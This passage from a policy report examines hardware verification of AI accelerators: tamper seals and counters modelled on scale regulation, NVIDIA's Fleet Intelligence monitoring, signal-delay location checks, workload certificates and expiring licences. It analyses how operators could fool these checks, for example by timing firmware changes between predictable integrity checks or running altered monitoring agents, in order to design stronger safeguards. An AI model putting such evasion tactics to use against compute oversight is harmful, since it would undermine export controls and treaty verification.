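and needs other evidence for the rest. NIAP's profile links its assumptions to broad objectives rather than to individual claims, so the regulator would have to work out most of these sets itself. For a typical server, the result might look like this:

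| Claim about a certified server | How the operator could affect it | What a distrustful regulator can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Its encryption functions give correct results | Only by altering the product | The claim, for an unaltered product |
| It rejects firmware without a valid signature | By attacking the chips directly | The claim against remote attackers |
| Only administrators can change its security settings | By choosing the administrators | Nothing useful |
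| Its log records administrators' actions | By deleting the log | Any copies that reached an outsider first |
| It keeps its keys secret | By opening the case | The claim against attackers outside the building |

Most of the claims that still hold concern attackers other than the operator. They are useful to a hospital worried about criminals on the internet, but much less useful to a treaty partner.

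NIAP lists physical attacks among the threats to a platform, including probing a chip, disturbing it to cause errors and reactivating features that the manufacturer had disabled. But in the milder of its two use cases for servers, NIAP relies on the data centre to keep such attackers out. It expects the data centre to provide considerable protection, and notes that data centres often monitor their machines for malware and odd behaviour. These protections can't be relied on when the operator is the suspect, because the guards and the people who monitor the machines work for the operator.

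### Physical access and the makers' threat models

Attestation also depends on who can reach the hardware. In 2025, researchers showed that physical access can defeat attestation on server processors.

The makers' stated threat models, including NVIDIA's, generally exclude sophisticated physical attacks. According to Ansari, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, takes the same position on confidential computing in general. He also quotes a report from RAND, a US research institute, which found that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". According to the report, the designers intended these features for clouds where several customers share the machines.

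A hospital that rents a protected GPU may reasonably accept the exclusion, because a cloud company caught attacking its own servers could lose its other customers. A treaty partner has less reason to accept it, because the other state may own the building, employ the staff and be willing to spend heavily on a model the treaty forbids.

Anyone who extracted a GPU's attestation key could sign a report describing any configuration, and the signature would pass every check. A report with a valid signature is therefore good evidence if the operator can only change settings, but weaker evidence if the operator may have opened the case.

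### Resistance, evidence and response

Tamper resistance, such as a hardened case, makes physical interference difficult. Tamper evidence, such as a numbered seal across a server's lid, makes interference visible afterwards but does not necessarily prevent it. Tamper response makes the device react to interference, for instance by erasing its keys when a sensor detects that someone has opened the case.

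A resistant case only delays a determined attacker. A seal is useless unless somebody inspects it and can tell it from a copy. A tamper response works with no inspector present, but a faulty sensor can trigger it and destroy a working machine.

The right protection depends on what the operator has promised. Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Part II* of a study of flexHEG that tamper evidence is enough to verify past use, provided that nobody could tamper with many devices undetected. For a guarantee about future use, they want a response to tampering that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can extract its keys or get around its rules.

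Tamper-evident seals may deter a covert adversary, because it wants others to believe that it is complying and a broken seal could expose it. An overt adversary doesn't mind being discovered. For example, a state that has decided to leave a treaty could cut the seals in front of the inspectors and go on using the chips.

The cost of a tamper response depends largely on false alarms, which Petrie and Aarne want to be rare. If one in a thousand accelerators wrongly disabled itself each year, a site with 100,000 would lose 100, far fewer than the 6,000 or so it might replace anyway. But false alarms may not be spread evenly. If a cooling failure set off the sensors in a whole hall, the operator could lose thousands of working accelerators in an afternoon, a risk few operators would accept voluntarily.

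### The case for nuclear-style safeguards

Ansari objects to classing hardware simply as tamper-proof or not, because the answer depends on the attacker. He distinguishes commercial, non-state and state adversaries.

Commercial operators might want to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties. Ansari expects them to attack mostly through software, for example by loading altered firmware where start-up checks are weak, or by disguising one kind of workload as another. Signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can in principle deal with such attacks, and accelerators like the H100 already have both in some form. His view depends on physical attacks remaining too expensive or difficult for commercial operators.

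Well-resourced groups outside government could also physically attack selected chips with commercially available equipment. States can go further, with specialised laboratories that can open a chip and alter its circuits. Ansari argues that even states could not do this to thousands of chips one at a time. A laboratory that needed a day per chip would take more than two years to falsify the reports of 808 Rubin GPUs. Those GPUs could reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations in about four days at NVIDIA's low-precision training rate of 3.5 × 10^16 operations per second each.

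He considers supply-chain interference a more serious threat from states. A back door inserted during design or manufacture can spread to a whole production run. Seals wouldn't reveal it, because the chip would already contain it when an inspector applied the seal.

Ansari concludes that imperfect protection can be enough. Against commercial and non-state adversaries, it should make cheating cost more than compliance. Against states, it should ensure that tampering leaves evidence others can find later by inspecting the site, cutting open sample chips or finding inconsistencies in a chip register. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which tracks declared nuclear material through facilities, inspects sites and uses surveillance equipment, environmental samples and satellite images. A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several of these methods at once.

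Random inspection works best against large-scale cheating. If an operator has tampered with 1,000 of its 100,000 accelerators, an inspector who examines 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. If the operator has tampered with only ten, the chance is about 3%. Both figures assume that the inspector always recognises tampering. Missing ten accelerators may not matter much for large training runs, since ten could contribute little to one.

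Ansari also describes limits to the nuclear analogy. Border guards can detect nuclear material because it is radioactive, but a crate of chips gives off nothing unusual. The non-proliferation system took decades to build. The product also differs, because anyone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can copy them. Ansari notes that the largest models' weights run to terabytes, which may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to notice.

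### Evidence found too late

An inspector might find a broken seal only after the operator has finished a forbidden training run. The 808 Rubin GPUs in the example, each running at 1.4 × 10^16 operations per second (40% of peak), would need about ten days to reach the AI Act's threshold. An inspector who came a month later would see that someone had opened the case, but the operator would already have the model and could have sent copies elsewhere, so confiscating the accelerators would not remove it.

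Inspectors can sometimes warn that a state has diverted nuclear material before it builds a weapon, because it may still need time to build one. There may be no time for such a warning once an AI training run is complete, because the trained model already exists.

Evidence of tampering is still useful when it arrives late. A treaty partner could end its own restraint, stop supplying chips or prepare for what the new model can do. The prospect of such responses may deter an operator that values its reputation for compliance, but not one that considers a single successful run worth the penalty. More frequent checks would shorten the delay in detecting tampering but not eliminate it.

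Tamper evidence therefore works better for a promise to keep accelerators in their evaluated configuration for five years than for a ban on one short run. If the relying party must prevent the run, it needs a tamper response or some other limit that works while the operator is using the hardware.

### Seals, counters and protected logs

A physical seal shows only whether someone has broken it. An electronic counter that only goes up shows how many changes have occurred since the last visit, and an electronic log can also record what changed and when.

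ISED, Canada's federal industry department, defines an event counter in its rules for weighing instruments as a non-resettable counter that goes up by one each time someone enters the adjustment mode and makes at least one change. An owner who altered ten settings in a single session would therefore add only one to the count. The inspector would know that something had changed but would need a log to find out what.

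A small change can also count more than once. *Audit Tallies*, Zebra's guide to one of the scales it makes, explains that switching from kilograms to pounds adds two to the parameter counter because the switch also turns off an automatic zero setting. An inspector who didn't know this might look for a second, hidden adjustment.

A log is useful against a dishonest owner only if the owner can't erase it. Zebra's *Event Log* describes such a log for equipment that measures the dimensions of objects. The log starts with a full list of the settings and software versions that matter legally, and it survives a factory reset. Officials can compare its entries with the certificate for that type of instrument. NIAP's server profile, by contrast, treats an administrator's deletion of the log as authorised.

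An operator might also try to push old records out of a log by making many harmless changes. Numbering the records makes this visible. Suppose a log holds 200 records and replaces the oldest when it is full. At the inspector's last visit the newest record was number 120, and now it is number 500. The log contains records 301 to 500, so the 180 records from 121 to 300 are missing. The inspector can't recover them but can demand an explanation.

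Some computing devices already store a number that can only rise. Petrie and Aarne describe rollback protection, which compares a firmware release's version number with this number, held in secure memory, and rejects releases that are too old. This prevents an operator from reinstalling firmware with a known flaw. But an operator that installs release 1.1 before it is certified may then be unable to return to the certified release 1.0.

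### How inspectors check scales

Scales are a helpful precedent because their owners hold them and can profit from altering them. A grain buyer whose scale reads 1% low pays for 99 tonnes and receives 100. *Handbook 44* (2025), NIST's model rules for commercial weighing and measuring equipment in the United States, bases the protection required for a scale on how someone can change its settings.

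| How someone can change the scale's settings | Required protection |
|---|---|
| Only at the scale itself | A physical seal or two counters |
| Remotely, after using a physical control at the scale | A physical seal or two counters on that control |
| Remotely, with no control or only a software control such as a password | A log with a counter |

When a scale has two counters, one counts changes to calibration, the adjustments that make its readings accurate, and the other counts changes to configuration, such as the size of the steps in which it shows weight. An inspector can therefore distinguish an owner who has repeatedly recalibrated the scale from one who has changed how it displays weight.

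For a scale that people can reconfigure remotely with a password, each log record must contain the counter's number, the setting, its new value, and the date and time. The inspector must be able to get a printed copy on site. The log needs room for ten records per protected setting, up to 1,000 in total.

The general rules in NIST's *Handbook 44* (2026) also treat an update to the software responsible for measurement as a sealable event, so the owner can't install one without leaving a trace. If several weighing elements share one seal or log, the records must identify changes to each element separately. The owner must also give inspectors access and supply any special equipment or labour they need.

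*FGIS Notice PN-18-07* (2018), the US Department of Agriculture's instructions for official grain weighing, requires the official who approves a scale to write down both counts, with the date, time and initials. Before official weighing starts, and after any break in service, an official compares the counts on the scale with the written ones. If the comparison suggests an unauthorised adjustment, officials take the scale out of official service until it passes a new test. The scale also needs recertification, and officials test it more often afterwards.

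USDA does not accept a password alone as protection, because the facility may control the password or not use one at all. The same rule seems right for AI servers, because an administrator's password can keep outsiders from changing the settings but can't stop the operator who employs the administrator.

Williams (2003), in *Inspecting Equipment with Audit Trails*, advises officials to consider a changed count together with test results, complaints and the business's history. Officials don't treat the change as proof of fraud. Williams also notes that electronic records typically differ between manufacturers, so the inspector first looks up the sealing instructions on the instrument's certificate.

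Handbook 44 also says that a business's equipment is not in proper order if its errors, even small ones, are predominantly in the owner's favour. A regulator of data centres could apply the same idea. If one operator's unexplained changes nearly always weakened protections, the pattern would justify an investigation even if each change had a plausible innocent cause.

Owners can also use these records to detect tampering by their own employees, according to *General-Audit Trails-with Scales (2003)*, a set of training slides. A data-centre company has the same interest, which might make it more willing to accept counters on its servers.

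### How certifiers handle changes to voting systems

Voting systems are closer to servers in that their security depends largely on software. In the United States, the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) certifies them after an accredited laboratory tests them.

Before the manufacturer receives a certificate, the EAC's *Testing & Certification Program Manual, Version 2.0*, also requires it to document a trusted build, deposit the software in a repository and create system identification tools. A trusted build is a controlled conversion of source code into the program the machines run, so that others can be confident the two correspond. Officials can use the identification tools to check whether an installed machine has the certified software.

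The EAC has a separate route for small, or "de minimis", changes. EAC's *NOC 09-03*, a notice on changes to a system's technical documentation, excludes from this route any change that could affect the system's reliability, functionality, capability or operability. An excluded change must pass modification testing before the EAC approves it. The EAC therefore classifies a change by its possible effects rather than by how many lines it alters, much as Common Criteria does.

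EAC's *NOC 19-01* extends the small-change route to software. The EAC's reasons are that cybersecurity threats develop quickly and that manufacturers need to respond when local requirements change. Server manufacturers face similar pressure to release security fixes, but many of their updates would probably be too large for this route. For example, an update that rewrites a GPU's startup code could affect the GPU's reliability and functions.

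A repository and a trusted build would be useful for AI hardware. NVIDIA currently calculates the reference values for its own releases, and relying parties have to accept them. If a neutral laboratory could watch NVIDIA build a release and keep a copy, it could calculate the hashes itself. A treaty partner would then have an independent reason to believe that a measurement belongs to the code the laboratory examined. NVIDIA would have to show outsiders valuable source code, and it might well refuse without pressure from a government or a large customer.

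Checking installed software is harder if the people who run the machines also run the checking tools. An election office could check its machines and report a match, but a distrustful voter would have only the office's word. Attestation can improve on this because someone outside the building can check the GPU's signed report. This works only while the signing key stays secret.

### Applying the precedents to accelerators

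Administrators can reconfigure an AI server remotely with a password, so under NIST's categories it would need a log with a counter. The log could have separate counters for firmware, security modes and replaced parts, as scales do for calibration and configuration. The server's root of trust would have to sign the counts together with the relying party's nonce, or the operator could report any number. NIST's rule about shared seals would also matter, because a seal on the lid of a server with eight accelerators can't show which accelerator someone changed, while a counter in each accelerator could.

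The relying party would keep its own copy of the last count, as a USDA official does. If the count was *c₀* at the last check and is *c₁* now, and the operator has declared changes that should add *d* to it, the unexplained part is

*u = (c₁ − c₀) − d*

Suppose the mode counter has gone from 210 to 262 and the operator has declared changes that account for 50 of the 52 increments. Then *u*, the number of undeclared changes, is 2, and the relying party can look for those two changes in the log. A *u* of zero is reassuring only if the declared changes were acceptable.

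A scale may go months between adjustments, so any increase in its counter stands out. A GPU that its operator divides each morning and rejoins each night changes twice a day. At that rate, a scale's three-digit counter would run out in 500 days. If it then returned to zero, the operator could keep changing the configuration until the counter matched the number the inspector wrote down. A 32-bit counter would easily solve this, since it could record one change every second for about 136 years. Deciding which changes to count is harder. If a regulator counted every routine division, the important changes would be hard to find among thousands of harmless ones.

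Secrecy is a greater obstacle for accelerators than for scales. The owner of a grain scale loses little if an inspector sees when someone last calibrated it. A detailed log from an AI data centre might show a competitor or a rival state how many accelerators a company linked together, when it began a large run and how often it failed. The log should therefore record that someone turned off protected mode, and for how long, but not what the GPU computed. Even this limited record might be too revealing for a military site.

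An inspector can test a scale's current accuracy with a known weight. If the scale is wrong, the past losses are mostly money, which the owner can repay. A regulator can use attestation to confirm an accelerator's present settings, but has no comparable test for what it computed while its protections were off. Recertifying the server would therefore restore confidence only in its future use.

The designers of scales did not have to expect an attacker with a state's laboratories. A grain dealer is unlikely to spend millions altering a counter inside a chip, because the fraud would not repay the expense. A state that wants a forbidden AI model might find it worthwhile. Regulators who copied the counters from scales would therefore still need stronger protection for the memory that stores the counts.

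Regulators would probably have to begin with new accelerators, as NIST did with scales. Its table of sealing methods doesn't apply to scales from before 1995. Accelerators already in use would have to rely more on physical seals, which are hard to manage in a busy data centre. At a site that replaces 16 accelerators a day, technicians would break at least that many seals during ordinary repairs. Someone the relying party trusts would have to watch each repair and apply a new seal, or broken seals would soon stop being useful evidence of tampering.

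## Monitoring a fleet between inspections

Inspectors who check seals and counters might visit a data centre a few times a year. Between visits, software on the servers can report which accelerators are present, what firmware they run and how busy they are. NVIDIA offers such a service, Fleet Intelligence, and announced in November 2026 that some customers outside the United States would have to use it. How much a regulator can rely on the reports depends mostly on which parts the operator could falsify.

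### What Fleet Intelligence collects

NVIDIA first presented the service as optional software to help operators find faults and unused capacity. The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server and enrols it through an NVIDIA account. The agent reads data from the GPUs, the host and the network, and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud service, which displays it on a dashboard. The agent cannot change the GPUs' settings. NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code so customers can see what it collects, and charges nothing for the service.

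The data include power use, temperature, workload, memory errors and the versions of the driver and operating system. By default, according to NVIDIA's administrator page *Configuration*, the agent sends health data every minute and checks the inventory every hour. It also monitors network links, which could help detect a change that attestation misses. If the network cards in two halls became busy at the same moment and stayed busy for days, a regulator would have reason to ask whether the operator had joined the halls into one cluster.

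The service also runs integrity checks once a day or whenever the operator asks. The agent sends each GPU's attestation report to NVIDIA's remote service, which returns a pass or a fail. According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, these checks apply to systems that are not in confidential-computing mode, so a pass doesn't show that the operator has kept that mode on.

The signed measurements are the only data here that an operator can't easily fake. Everything else passes through software on a machine that the operator controls, and an operator could modify the published source code to send false temperatures or serial numbers. Without changing the code, an administrator can switch off the integrity checks, leave out some kinds of data or lengthen the interval between checks. NVIDIA's configuration page gives a minimum interval of five minutes but no maximum. NVIDIA's *Usage* describes a single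 command that disconnects a server from the service.

These options are sensible for a company that monitors its own machines. For an audit, NVIDIA would have to prescribe the settings and require operators to explain any missing check. The auditor should also get the records directly from NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, operators can download an inventory report as a spreadsheet, which they could edit before handing it over.

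In the guide, a machine's location is a label that the operator sets. Operators assign machines to "compute zones", which can represent data centres, states or countries, and they can change these assignments later. If an operator shipped a server abroad without updating its label, the dashboard could still show the old country. The guide doesn't mention any measurement that would reveal the error.

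### H100 and H200 chips abroad

Fleet Intelligence's integrity checks work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. The service can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but without attestation. If an overseas company with only H100s installed the agent on every server, the service would still receive nothing signed by a GPU.

Suppose such a company owns 2,000 H100s and secretly sells 500 of them to a buyer in China. It could run a modified agent that keeps reporting serial numbers and plausible temperatures for the missing 500. With Blackwell GPUs, this would fail at the next integrity check, because only the missing GPUs have the keys to sign the answers. To pass, the company would need the buyer's help to forward each challenge to China and return the reply, and a location check could expose the forwarding.

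Hopper GPUs already sign attestation reports for confidential computing, so the gap is in the Fleet Intelligence service rather than in the chip. A regulator worried about H100s abroad could require their operators to run that kind of attestation separately. Otherwise, it has to treat a Hopper inventory in Fleet Intelligence as the operator's own declaration, which can help find inconsistencies but is weak evidence that the chips are there.

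### The requirement of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes the purpose, which is to let customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department. NVIDIA also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement covers "some" overseas providers, so there may be exceptions.

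NVIDIA said the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist worldwide, although not all of those chips are NVIDIA's and many are in the United States. NVIDIA's figure does not show how many of the covered GPUs are abroad or how many can attest.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's announcement gave neither a start date nor the method for checking location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties. NVIDIA might deny new chips to an operator that ignored the requirement, but this is a guess.

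Three days later, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. In his prepared statement, he said that NVIDIA had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but that no company could stop smuggling alone (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*). The Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026) reports that, under questioning, he said he believed people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA's chips. In May 2025 he had told reporters there was no evidence of any diversion.

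NVIDIA sells chips to computer makers, which sell complete systems to data centres and cloud companies. Huang said NVIDIA had little visibility beyond its direct customers, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. NVIDIA can therefore enforce the new requirement only against operators it knows about. The shell company in the Malaysian smuggling case bought its chips from a reseller, and a company like that would be unlikely to enrol them.

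The hearing also showed the limits of site visits. NVIDIA stopped shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, after NVIDIA's inspectors could not open certain boxes at a site in Malaysia. Huang said NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Software could not have resolved the doubt about those boxes, because a boxed accelerator has no power and can't run an agent or answer a challenge.

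### Location from signal delay

A checker can limit where a GPU might be by timing its answers. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the GPU a challenge, and the GPU returns a reply that authenticates its identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time between challenge and reply sets a maximum distance:

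*d ≤ v × t / 2*

where *d* is the distance from the server to the GPU, *v* is the speed of the signal and *t* is the round-trip time. The division by two is there because the signal has to make the journey twice. In optical fibre, light covers about 200,000 km per second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the GPU at most about 1,000 km away.

Suppose a GPU is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server there receives its reply to a challenge after 10 milliseconds. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, so a round trip by fibre would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler could leave a computer in Kuala Lumpur to forward the challenge and make the reply appear to come from a Malaysian internet address, but the signal would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back.

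The operator can't make a reply arrive early, so it can't make a distant GPU look close. Delaying the reply only widens the bound on the GPU's distance, which leaves its location less certain. Network congestion may also delay replies from an honest operator's GPU, so the checker can repeat the challenge many times and keep the fastest reply, since one quick reply is enough to establish the bound.

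Several details affect the accuracy:

- Radio signals through air travel about 50% faster than light in fibre. A checker that wants a bound no forwarding scheme could beat should use the speed of light in a vacuum, which extends the 1,000 km to 1,500 km.
- The GPU needs time to sign its reply. If signing takes 20 milliseconds and the checker makes no allowance for it, the fibre bound grows by 2,000 km.
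- A server near a border needs very fast replies. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in under 1.5 milliseconds to rule China out.

Adding landmark servers narrows the area where the GPU could be, because it has to be within range of all of them. The method still fails if the operator extracts the GPU's key, because a computer next to a landmark server could then sign the replies with it.

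NVIDIA has apparently built something similar. According to PC Gamer, Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had software that could estimate which country its GPUs were in, using communication delays and the GPUs' confidential-computing features. NVIDIA hasn't said how it will check location, so it is unclear whether audits will use this software. If they rely on the operator's zone labels or on internet addresses instead, they will be much easier for a smuggler to deceive.

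### Objections to location checks

Much of the public debate concerns the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks on exported chips. Hoefer (2025) makes the fullest case against the bill in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, arguing that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without context. For example, a GPU in Singapore might be serving a US company or an intermediary with ties to China.

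Delay measurements can't identify the customer, but officials could still use the rough location they provide, without tracking every chip in real time. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that BIS currently has no idea which exported chips to investigate first. A country-level check would let it set aside the chips that smugglers have very probably not moved and focus on the rest. This would considerably help an agency with few inspectors, even if the check proves nothing about any remaining chip.

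Some of engineers' doubts about feasibility concern technology other than timed replies. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys says that almost all ways of locating a device in real time need radio or network technology in the chip, and someone to map the signals around it. Timed replies need a network connection and landmark servers, but no satellite receiver or map of wireless signals. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes exist on H100s. Trade associations reply that nobody has validated the technology at global scale. The campaigners call this a catch-22, since opposing deployment prevents the validation. They have a point, but a prototype on a few H100s is poor evidence of how many false alarms a worldwide system would produce.

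Hoefer expects attackers to spoof or target any feature that reports a chip's location, and thinks the resulting records could expose sensitive sites. BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors* (2025) reports that in August 2025 NVIDIA asked US policymakers to drop proposals it associated with backdoors and kill switches, which it called a gift to hackers. Fleet Intelligence avoids the worst of this danger because its agent can only read data and can't shut a GPU down. The records are still a risk, because a spy who broke into a service that covers 100,000 GPUs might learn which data centres are the busiest and which are running old software. A location service could reduce the damage by keeping only the result of each check and deleting the detailed measurements.

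Hoefer also argues that compliance would burden honest companies while smugglers found ways round it. The software itself seems to add little to that burden, since NVIDIA says its agent should use less than 1% of the processor and 500 megabytes of memory. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, concedes that software checks are easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware, but considers them a cheap deterrent, especially for large data-centre projects. The greater expense for honest operators would probably be staff time spent explaining false alarms, so the burden depends on how regulators treat a GPU that doesn't respond.

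A GPU may fail to answer a challenge because it has broken, because a firewall has blocked the challenge, or because it is being smuggled to China. At the site of 100,000 accelerators in the earlier example, technicians replace about 16 a day, so a regulator that investigated every silent GPU would mostly investigate repairs. Patterns across many GPUs are more useful. If 2,400 GPUs, the number in the Malaysian case, stopped answering in the same week, ordinary failures would be unlikely to explain it. A smuggler could instead hide the removals among the repairs by taking five GPUs a day, but removing 2,400 would then take 480 days, and a requirement to return broken parts to the manufacturer could expose the scheme much earlier.

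Idle chips have the same problem for longer. An operator may legitimately keep spares on a shelf, or receive a shipment months before its building has power. An unpowered accelerator cannot train anything, so its failure to respond is less urgent, but someone could smuggle it across a border in that time. A regulator could require operators to power up each stored accelerator on a test bench every 30 days so that it can respond, and send inspectors to count the ones that don't. Smugglers would then have about a month before a missing chip was noticed, but honest operators would have some tedious extra work.

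### How much a daily check misses

Even if every GPU answers every challenge, an operator can change something between two checks and restore it before the next. Suppose a GPU has one integrity check every 24 hours, and the operator loads forbidden firmware for six hours. If the change starts at a random time, the chance that a check falls within it is 6/24, or 25%. The check misses the change 75% of the time. More generally, for a change of length *L* and an interval *T* between checks, with *L* no longer than *T*,

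*P(missed) = 1 − L / T*

If the operator makes the same six-hour change on eight machines, and each machine is checked once a day at an independent random time, the chance that all eight checks miss it is 0.75⁸, or about 10%. At least one check catches it about 90% of the time.

| Length of the change | One machine, one check a day | One machine, four checks a day | At least one of eight machines, one check a day each |
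|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4% caught | 17% caught | 29% caught |
| 6 hours | 25% caught | 100% caught | 90% caught |
| 12 hours | 50% caught | 100% caught | 99.6% caught |

These figures assume that a check takes no time, always detects a change that is in place, and never detects one that has been reversed. They also assume that the operator doesn't time the change around the schedule of checks. If all eight machines were checked at the same moment, the chance of catching a six-hour change would fall back to 25%, because the eight checks would succeed or fail together.

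The assumption about timing is the least realistic for Fleet Intelligence. The agent runs on the operator's server, so the operator can see when a check happens. If checks ran at a fixed 24-hour interval, the operator could change the firmware just after one check and restore it 23 hours later, and no check would detect the change. To prevent this, someone outside the data centre has to choose when the checks happen.

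If a regulator checks a machine at one random time each calendar day, an operator checked at 2 a.m. knows that it is safe until midnight. The regulator can prevent this by making a check equally likely at every moment, regardless of when the last one was. With an average of one check a day, the chance of missing a six-hour change is then *e*^(−6/24), or about 78%. This is slightly worse than the 75% for one check per calendar day, but the operator cannot exploit the schedule. If eight machines are changed for the same six hours and checked independently, the chance of catching at least one is about 86%.

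Checks could be as frequent as every five minutes, NVIDIA's minimum interval, but a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would then generate 28.8 million checks a day, about 333 a second. Occasional checks at unpredictable times seem more sensible for most purposes, particularly if a signed counter records the changes between them.

Occasional checks are also much better at detecting long projects than short ones. In six hours, the 808 Rubin GPUs in the earlier examples, running at 40% of their peak rate, could do about 2.4% of the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. An operator that needed forbidden firmware for a whole run of that size would have to use it in about 41 six-hour sessions. If each session had a 75% chance of going undetected by the daily check on a single machine, the chance of all 41 going undetected would be about eight in a million. A six-hour change is more worrying when the forbidden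 act is itself short, such as copying a model's weights out of protected memory.

The operator might stop the agent for six hours rather than risk a failed check. The gap in the minute-by-minute data would show the interruption but not the reason for it. A regulator could allow a certain number of unexplained interruptions a month and inspect any site that exceeds it.

### Certificates for workloads

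Integrity and location checks establish what a machine is and roughly where it is. A treaty might depend on what the machine computed, for instance if it banned training above a certain size. Hardware-backed workload certificates, which are signed statements of what a machine was used for, would address this. Baker and colleagues analyse them as part of verification by features built into chips.

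In a simple version, the operator would declare a job and deposit the program, the starting model and the training data with a checker that both sides trust, or keep them in sealed storage. When the job began, trusted software on the accelerators would hash the program, model and data it loaded. It would count the operations, record the start and finish times, hash the resulting model and sign the whole record. The checker would compare the recorded hashes with those of the declared files. If the treaty also required safety tests, a protected machine could run them on a model with the same final hash and sign the result, so that the other state would learn the score without seeing the model.

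An operator might still declare a harmless-looking program that reads further instructions from its data and trains something else, and the hashes would match. Such disguises are one reason Baker and colleagues consider workload verification an open problem. Many accelerators already in use may also be too insecure to produce believable certificates, and their owners might have to replace them.

An operator could also submit genuine certificates for its permitted jobs and omit a forbidden one. To detect this, inspectors would have to compare the certified work with the site's total capacity. Over three days, the 808 Rubin GPUs at 40% of peak could perform about 2.9 × 10^24 operations. If the certificates accounted for only 2.2 × 10^24, about a quarter of the expected work would be missing. The cause might be a hidden job, or just idle hours and inefficient code. Baker and colleagues suggest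 using power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing a site has done, but they say that predicting a job's normal efficiency and power use is still an unsolved problem.

Baker and colleagues also propose network taps, devices that copy the data passing between accelerators so that a checker can compare it with the declared job. A tap would be particularly useful when an operator links two halls together, because it would capture traffic that per-machine attestation doesn't cover. Both sides could inspect the taps before installing them, so neither would have to trust the accelerators' manufacturer. The researchers think external devices could be the best way to make existing hardware verifiable, though the strongest versions would still need redesigned components next to the chips.

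## Limits that operators cannot change alone

Network taps, seals and daily checks can reveal a forbidden training run, but they cannot stop it. A limit built into the hardware might stop it. Some limits are permanent, and others can be lifted only with permission from somebody besides the operator. In the second case, the regulator has to trust whoever can give that permission, and operators may need permission for ordinary repairs too.

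### Features disabled at manufacture

A chip maker can leave a function out of a design or blow a fuse before sale to disable part of the chip. These limits are in the silicon, so no firmware or driver can remove them, and there is no unlock key to steal. The operator can still change the rest of the configuration.

According to *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS, NVIDIA and AMD designed the H20 and similar slower chips to stay within the performance thresholds that US export rules set in 2022 and 2023. A regulator can rely on such a built-in limit whatever the operator installs later. But the limit applies to each chip, so an operator can partly make up for it by connecting more of them. It is also permanent, so if a government later lowers its threshold, the chips already exported stay as fast as they were.

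Permanent limits don't interfere with most maintenance, as long as spare parts have the same limits. However, a regulator should not forbid all later changes to fuses, because NVIDIA repairs some faulty memory by blowing fuses.

### Firmware that cannot go backwards

A limit in firmware is easier to revise than one in hardware, but only the holder of the manufacturer's signing key can revise it. The chip also needs rollback protection to keep operators from undoing a revision. For this, it stores a minimum firmware version number that can only increase. Petrie (2024) calls this number a ratchet in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*.

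If the manufacturer adds an export limit in release 8, then until someone raises the ratchet to 8, an operator can escape the limit by reinstalling release 7. The factory can raise the ratchet on new chips, but owners would have to raise it on chips already sold. Petrie therefore wants attestation reports to include the ratchet's value, so that a regulator can check whether owners have raised it.

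The ratchet doesn't force operators to install newer releases. If release 8 has a flaw that lets operators bypass the limit, an operator can keep exploiting it by never installing release 9. The limit also depends on the manufacturer keeping its key safe and its releases free of mistakes. In 2021, for example, NVIDIA restricted cryptocurrency mining on some gaming GPUs and then released a driver that lifted the restriction on one of them.

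The main drawback for honest operators is that they can't go back to a release that worked if a new one causes crashes. Spares can cause trouble too. If a replacement GPU arrives with its ratchet at 9, it can't run release 8 like the other seven GPUs in its server, so the server can't return to a configuration certified with release 8.

### Licences that expire

Petrie's main proposal uses signed firmware for offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. The licence is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles. When the chip starts, it checks that the regulator's signature is valid, that the licence names this chip, and that the serial number is higher than any it has used. It then records the serial number and starts counting down the allowed cycles. At zero it halts until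 it finds another licence. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

The licence controls whether the chip runs but not its settings, so an operator with a week's licence could run it all week with protected mode off. But the regulator can attach conditions to the next licence, such as proof that the chip has the latest firmware. CNAS counts this as an advantage because owners would have to keep installing security fixes.

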